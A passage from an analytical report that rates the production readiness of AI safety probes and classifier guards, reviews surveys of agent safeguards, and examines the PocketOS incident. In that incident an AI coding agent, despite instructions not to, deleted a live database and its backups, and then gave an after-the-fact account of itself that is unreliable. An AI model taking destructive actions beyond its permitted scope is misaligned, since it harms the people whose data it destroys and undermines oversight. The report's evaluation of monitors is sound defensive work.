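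The speed measurements are much less useful. Khatri ran GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on a laptop without a graphics processor. The differences in speed were too small to separate from ordinary variation. Eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model took. On a server that takes only 10 milliseconds per token, the same probes would add about 13% if they took equally long. Khatri makes no claim about speed on graphics processors, so the tests by Alfano and colleagues remain the better guide.

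Running a probe in the background avoids delaying the model, but some activations can go unchecked. When Khatri deliberately slowed a probe, it processed only about half of them. Making the model wait for the probe instead roughly halved the model's speed. In vLLM, waiting for one user's probe also delays everyone else in the same batch.

Undercurrent's connection to vLLM is still experimental. By default it does not run models split across several processors, which rules out many large models. It also requires a slower mode and does not work with vLLM's standard server command alone. Undercurrent is therefore reasonable for prototypes, but a team should run its own load tests before using it for customers. Khatri also advises against making a probe the only safety control.

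### Levels for the operators and for other teams

The table rates each system for the company that runs it, on the published evidence.

| System and operator | Level before caps | Caps that apply | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes for personal data, Rakuten | 7 | Advantage over a simple baseline | 4 |
| Persona Guardrail, Uber | 8 | Replication, adversaries | 6 |
| Self-updating guard, Sangfor | 8 | Replication, adversaries | 6 |
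| Cyber-misuse probes, Google | 7 | Replication, adversaries | 6 |
| Weapons classifiers with a probe, Anthropic | 7 | Replication | 6 |

Rakuten's rating is low because DeBERTa, a smaller model, did the job at least as well. If Rakuten added enough other probes to the same second model that they became cheaper than separate fine-tuned models, the cap would lift and the level could rise to 6. Anthropic's classifiers are closest to level 7, because their only remaining cap would lift if an outside group measured and published their error rates. Anthropic's text-based monitors already run in production, but by Lindsey's account they are not ready for level 8 as a main defence.

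Other teams start at a lower level. A guard like Uber's is the easiest to copy, because a team needs only a general model and a list of what its agent may do. The copy starts at level 3, and the team needs its own labelled messages to take it past level 4. The same applies to a probe on a second model. Undercurrent can help a team with open weights get a probe to level 4, but it provides no evidence about the probe's accuracy.

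Sangfor's customers should treat its guard as level 4 until they have tested it on their own messages. A company that builds on a protected Claude model benefits from Anthropic's classifiers without running them, but those classifiers cover a narrow subject, so the company still needs its own detector for fraud, personal data or anything else they don't cover.

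## Surveys of engineering teams and records of failures

Uber and Sangfor published detailed descriptions of their safeguards, but most teams that adopt safeguards publish nothing about them. Surveys reach some of these teams, and news reports cover a few serious failures. Both kinds of evidence come from ordinary use, but neither measures how often a safeguard works.

### Which safeguards teams report using

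*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI agents in use. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 valid survey responses, 86 of them about systems in a pilot or in full production. They recruited respondents through a conference, a meet-up, an online course and social networks. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated.

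Every question was optional, and only 31 respondents with deployed systems said how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% relied on human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the share of similar teams that rely on human review could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human review. Some had experts review the judge's low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of its high-confidence ones. The random sample is worth copying, because without it a team can't measure how often the high-confidence verdicts are wrong.

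These methods mostly check whether an answer is correct rather than whether it is safe. The interviewed teams put output quality ahead of security and restricted agents to limit the damage they could do, for example by letting them read data but not change anything. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Two larger surveys from 2026 also found that teams rely heavily on approvals and permissions. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other workers, and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved system changes. Only 59% of respondents used agents at work, so the 60% presumably refers to those users. Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* received 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. When asked "What infrastructure or controls do you use to manage agent behavior?",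 73% chose human approvals and 60% chose access controls. Among teams with agents, the share whose agents can write data rose from 52% to 90% in a year, and 25% gave their agents full autonomy.

In the same survey, only 15% of respondents put safety or policy among the things they monitor most closely. They could choose at most three answers, so a team that checks every output with a guard might still have chosen quality, cost and user satisfaction. The 15% therefore measures priorities rather than how many teams use safety checks. Two suppliers and an investor ran the survey, and nearly a quarter of the respondents were founders or chief technology officers, so it probably over-represents young companies that are keen on AI.

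Suppliers' surveys can also make protection look more common than it is. *State of Agent Engineering*, published by LangChain, which sells tracing tools, found that 89% of organisations had some form of observability for their agents and 62% had detailed tracing. A trace records each step an agent takes, which helps a team work out afterwards why a file disappeared, but it doesn't check whether a command is dangerous.

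None of these figures separates probes, sparse autoencoders or classifier guards, so they can't show how many ordinary teams run one. The interviews by Pan and colleagues give indirect evidence, since 17 of the 20 teams used closed models, which rules out probes and sparse autoencoders on the main model.

### Official figures

The best sample comes from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 randomly selected businesses between August and December 2025. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* gives a response rate of 7%, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible contacts. The businesses that answered may differ from those that did not, and weighting by size and sector only partly corrects for this.

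Ipsos asked the 31% of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes" to manage the risks of AI. Of these businesses, 24% said yes, 38% said no but that they might add some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to. The main report describes the 38% as planning to add them, which is stronger than the answer they chose.

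Some of these businesses had no AI to protect yet, since only 21% of all businesses had adopted any. Suppose that every business that answered yes had already adopted AI:

- Businesses with AI safeguards: 24% of 31% = 7.4% of all businesses.
- As a share of businesses that had adopted AI: 7.4 / 21 = 35%.

At most about a third of adopters therefore had any such practice. The question was also so broad that a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot would count as a yes, just as a carefully tested guard would.

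Results were much more favourable in the World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*, where 64% of organisations reported security reviews of AI tools before deployment (40% periodic reviews and 24% a single review) and about a third had no process. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the sample as 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector security leaders from 92 countries. These respondents probably work for larger and better-protected organisations than a typical British business, and they answered a different question. The gap between the two surveys is a good reason not to quote either figure without its sample and wording.

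There are no sound data on who maintains AI safeguards, and the nearest figures concern cyber security in general. About half of British businesses (48%) had an outside security provider, and in businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of the people in charge of security had a dedicated IT job. A business that small is unlikely to have anyone who can reset a guard's threshold after an update. Larger teams also have trouble with updates. Pan and colleagues found that some kept an old model running beside the new one because the new version broke their agent's workflow.

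### Recommended, used or evaluated

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) analysed 266 academic papers, blog posts, guides and other sources, and found that people rarely test the safeguards they recommend. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a language model write it, often without reading the code line by line. The safeguards are controls on that code, such as automted tests, human review and sandboxes (closed environments where a program can't damage anything outside). They are not probes or guards, so the findings apply to those techniques only by analogy.

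The researchers counted each safeguard once for every source that discussed it, which gave 272 items. The source only recommended the safeguard in 149 items (55%), described it in use in 85 (31%) and evaluated it in 38 (14%).

| Safeguard | Evaluations | Beneficial | Mixed | Failed or left the problem in place | No separate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and other validation | 22 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
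| Human review | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Sandboxing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 16 of the 272 items, or 6%, came with an evaluation that found a clear benefit. Some of those evaluations tested a whole tool that included the safeguard, so the safeguard's own contribution is unknown. In one of the four failures, which is especially relevant to detectors, code with security flaws passed its functional tests because they checked only whether the program did its job.

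The review has two weaknesses. Thirty of the 38 evaluations came from outside the peer-reviewed literature, many of them in reports on tools or systems. One researcher decided whether each item was recommended, used or evaluated, and nobody checked those decisions. A second reader might change the exact percentages, but would have to reclassify a great many items to make evaluation look common.

### Why adoption is not evidence of reliability

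Teams adopt safeguards for many reasons unrelated to error rates. One business interviewed for the British survey was looking into a security certificate only because clients were asking for it. A charity was considering another mainly to satisfy insurers, not because it found the certificate particularly useful. A company might buy a guard for the same reasons and then appear in a survey as a satisfied adopter.

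A safeguard's false alarms also draw complaints from users, while the attacks it misses may never be discovered. A team could run a safeguard for a year, hear few complaints and conclude that it works, although one that flagged nothing would draw even fewer.

Teams that give the same survey answer can have very different protection. "Human approval" may mean an engineer who reads every command or a tired employee who clicks "accept" 200 times a day. Two teams with the same guard could also have quite different miss rates if their users write differently. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) cites research in which systems rejected unsafe operations less often when the request was in ordinary language than when it was in code.

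### A deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent, made by Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway stored the data. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and chose a destructive way to deal with it. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account, in which a single call to Railway removed the database and the backups stored at the same level.

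Several safeguards could have prevented or limited the loss. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that PocketOS ran the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment.

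| Safeguard | Present? | Did it fail? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction against destructive commands | Yes | Yes | Chandler's report and the agent's own statement |
| Restricted access for the agent | No, or not enough to matter | There was nothing to fail | The agent was able to delete the database |
| Confirmation step at Railway | No | There was nothing to fail | TechRadar's report |
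| Backups | Yes | In part | Crane's account and Railway's statement |
| Detector that checks commands before they run | Not established | Not established | Cursor's logs could settle it |

The first reports made the loss look permanent. Crane wrote that the company was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data, and that it keeps disaster backups as well as users' backups (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). A team that read only the first reports would wrongly conclude that every backup had failed.

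Much of the coverage quoted the agent's explanation, which included "I guessed instead of verifying". This is weak evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain its behaviour writes a plausible account from the text of the conversation, without any record of its earlier computation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to distrust agents' reports about themselves. Crane's account is first-hand but one-sided, since he blames Cursor and Railway although his own company had let the agent work on live systems.

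The case is still good evidence that a written instruction doesn't block anything. An instruction makes a bad action less likely, whereas a login without permission to delete would have stopped this one whatever the agent decided. The case is much weaker evidence about guards and probes. To judge them, an investigator would need to know whether a detector examined the command, what score it gave and where the threshold was. An investigator can't learn that from a customer's post and the news reports about it. A court or regulator could demand the logs, so its findings would be much stronger evidence.

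Adding a detector might not have saved the database either, because the hand-written rules in Yang's tests did badly on this kind of action.

### The missing count of uneventful cases

Failure reports don't include cases in which nothing went wrong. For example, suppose 10,000 teams run agents and 7,300 of them require human approval.

| | Teams | Serious failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
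| With human approval | 7,300 | 73 | 1% |
| Without human approval | 2,700 | 54 | 2% |

Teams that require approval fail half as often, yet they account for 73 of the 127 failures, or 57%. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that approval is useless or even harmful. Calculating the last column requires the number of teams in each group, which news reports don't provide. Even with those numbers, the comparison could mislead, because teams that require approval may be more careful in other ways.

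Published failures are also unrepresentative of all failures. Only 40% of British businesses that had noticed a security breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Large businesses were more likely than the smallest ones to have noticed a breach (69% against 42%), and the government suggests that small organisations may be worse at spotting them. An organisation with good monitoring can therefore look less safe than one that never checks. These figures cover cyber security in general, but AI failures probably follow the same pattern.

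The same incident can also be recorded several times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists a forum post from May 2026 about an agent that wiped a Railway database in nine seconds. The post is probably another report of the PocketOS case. The guide uses such posts only as corroboration, which is sensible.

Benchmarks can't supply the missing rate of incidents in production. The guide cites a test in which agents both completed the task and showed a predefined sign of unsafe behaviour in 66% of 6,560 runs, but warns that this figure is not a production incident rate.

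### What this evidence can do to a rating

Surveys can't raise a readiness level, because a team's statement that it uses a guard includes neither the task nor the error rates, but they can reveal likely caps. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models, so the access cap would hold a probe on their main model at level 4. Fifteen had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. A team without such a set for its agent's main job probably has no labelled harmful cases either, which would limit its detectors to level 4. If nobody on the team can say who repeats the tests after an update, the maintenance cap of 6 applies.

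The effect of a failure depends on what the team had claimed. A single confirmed miss disproves the claim that a safeguard always works, but it is compatible with a miss rate of 2%. The team should find out why the miss happened. If it involved a kind of action that the tests never covered, that action counts as a new task, and the detector is at level 4 for it. If the miss followed an untested update, the maintenance cap applies. A failure that occurred when no detector was running is no reason to lower any detector's rating.

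A failure record could support a higher rating only if it also included the cases where nothing went wrong. For an agent that can delete data, the record would need to list every attempted deletion, whether the detector flagged it, and whether a later check showed that the detector was right. A team can start keeping this record on the first day of a pilot, and it would count as evidence for levels 7 to 9.
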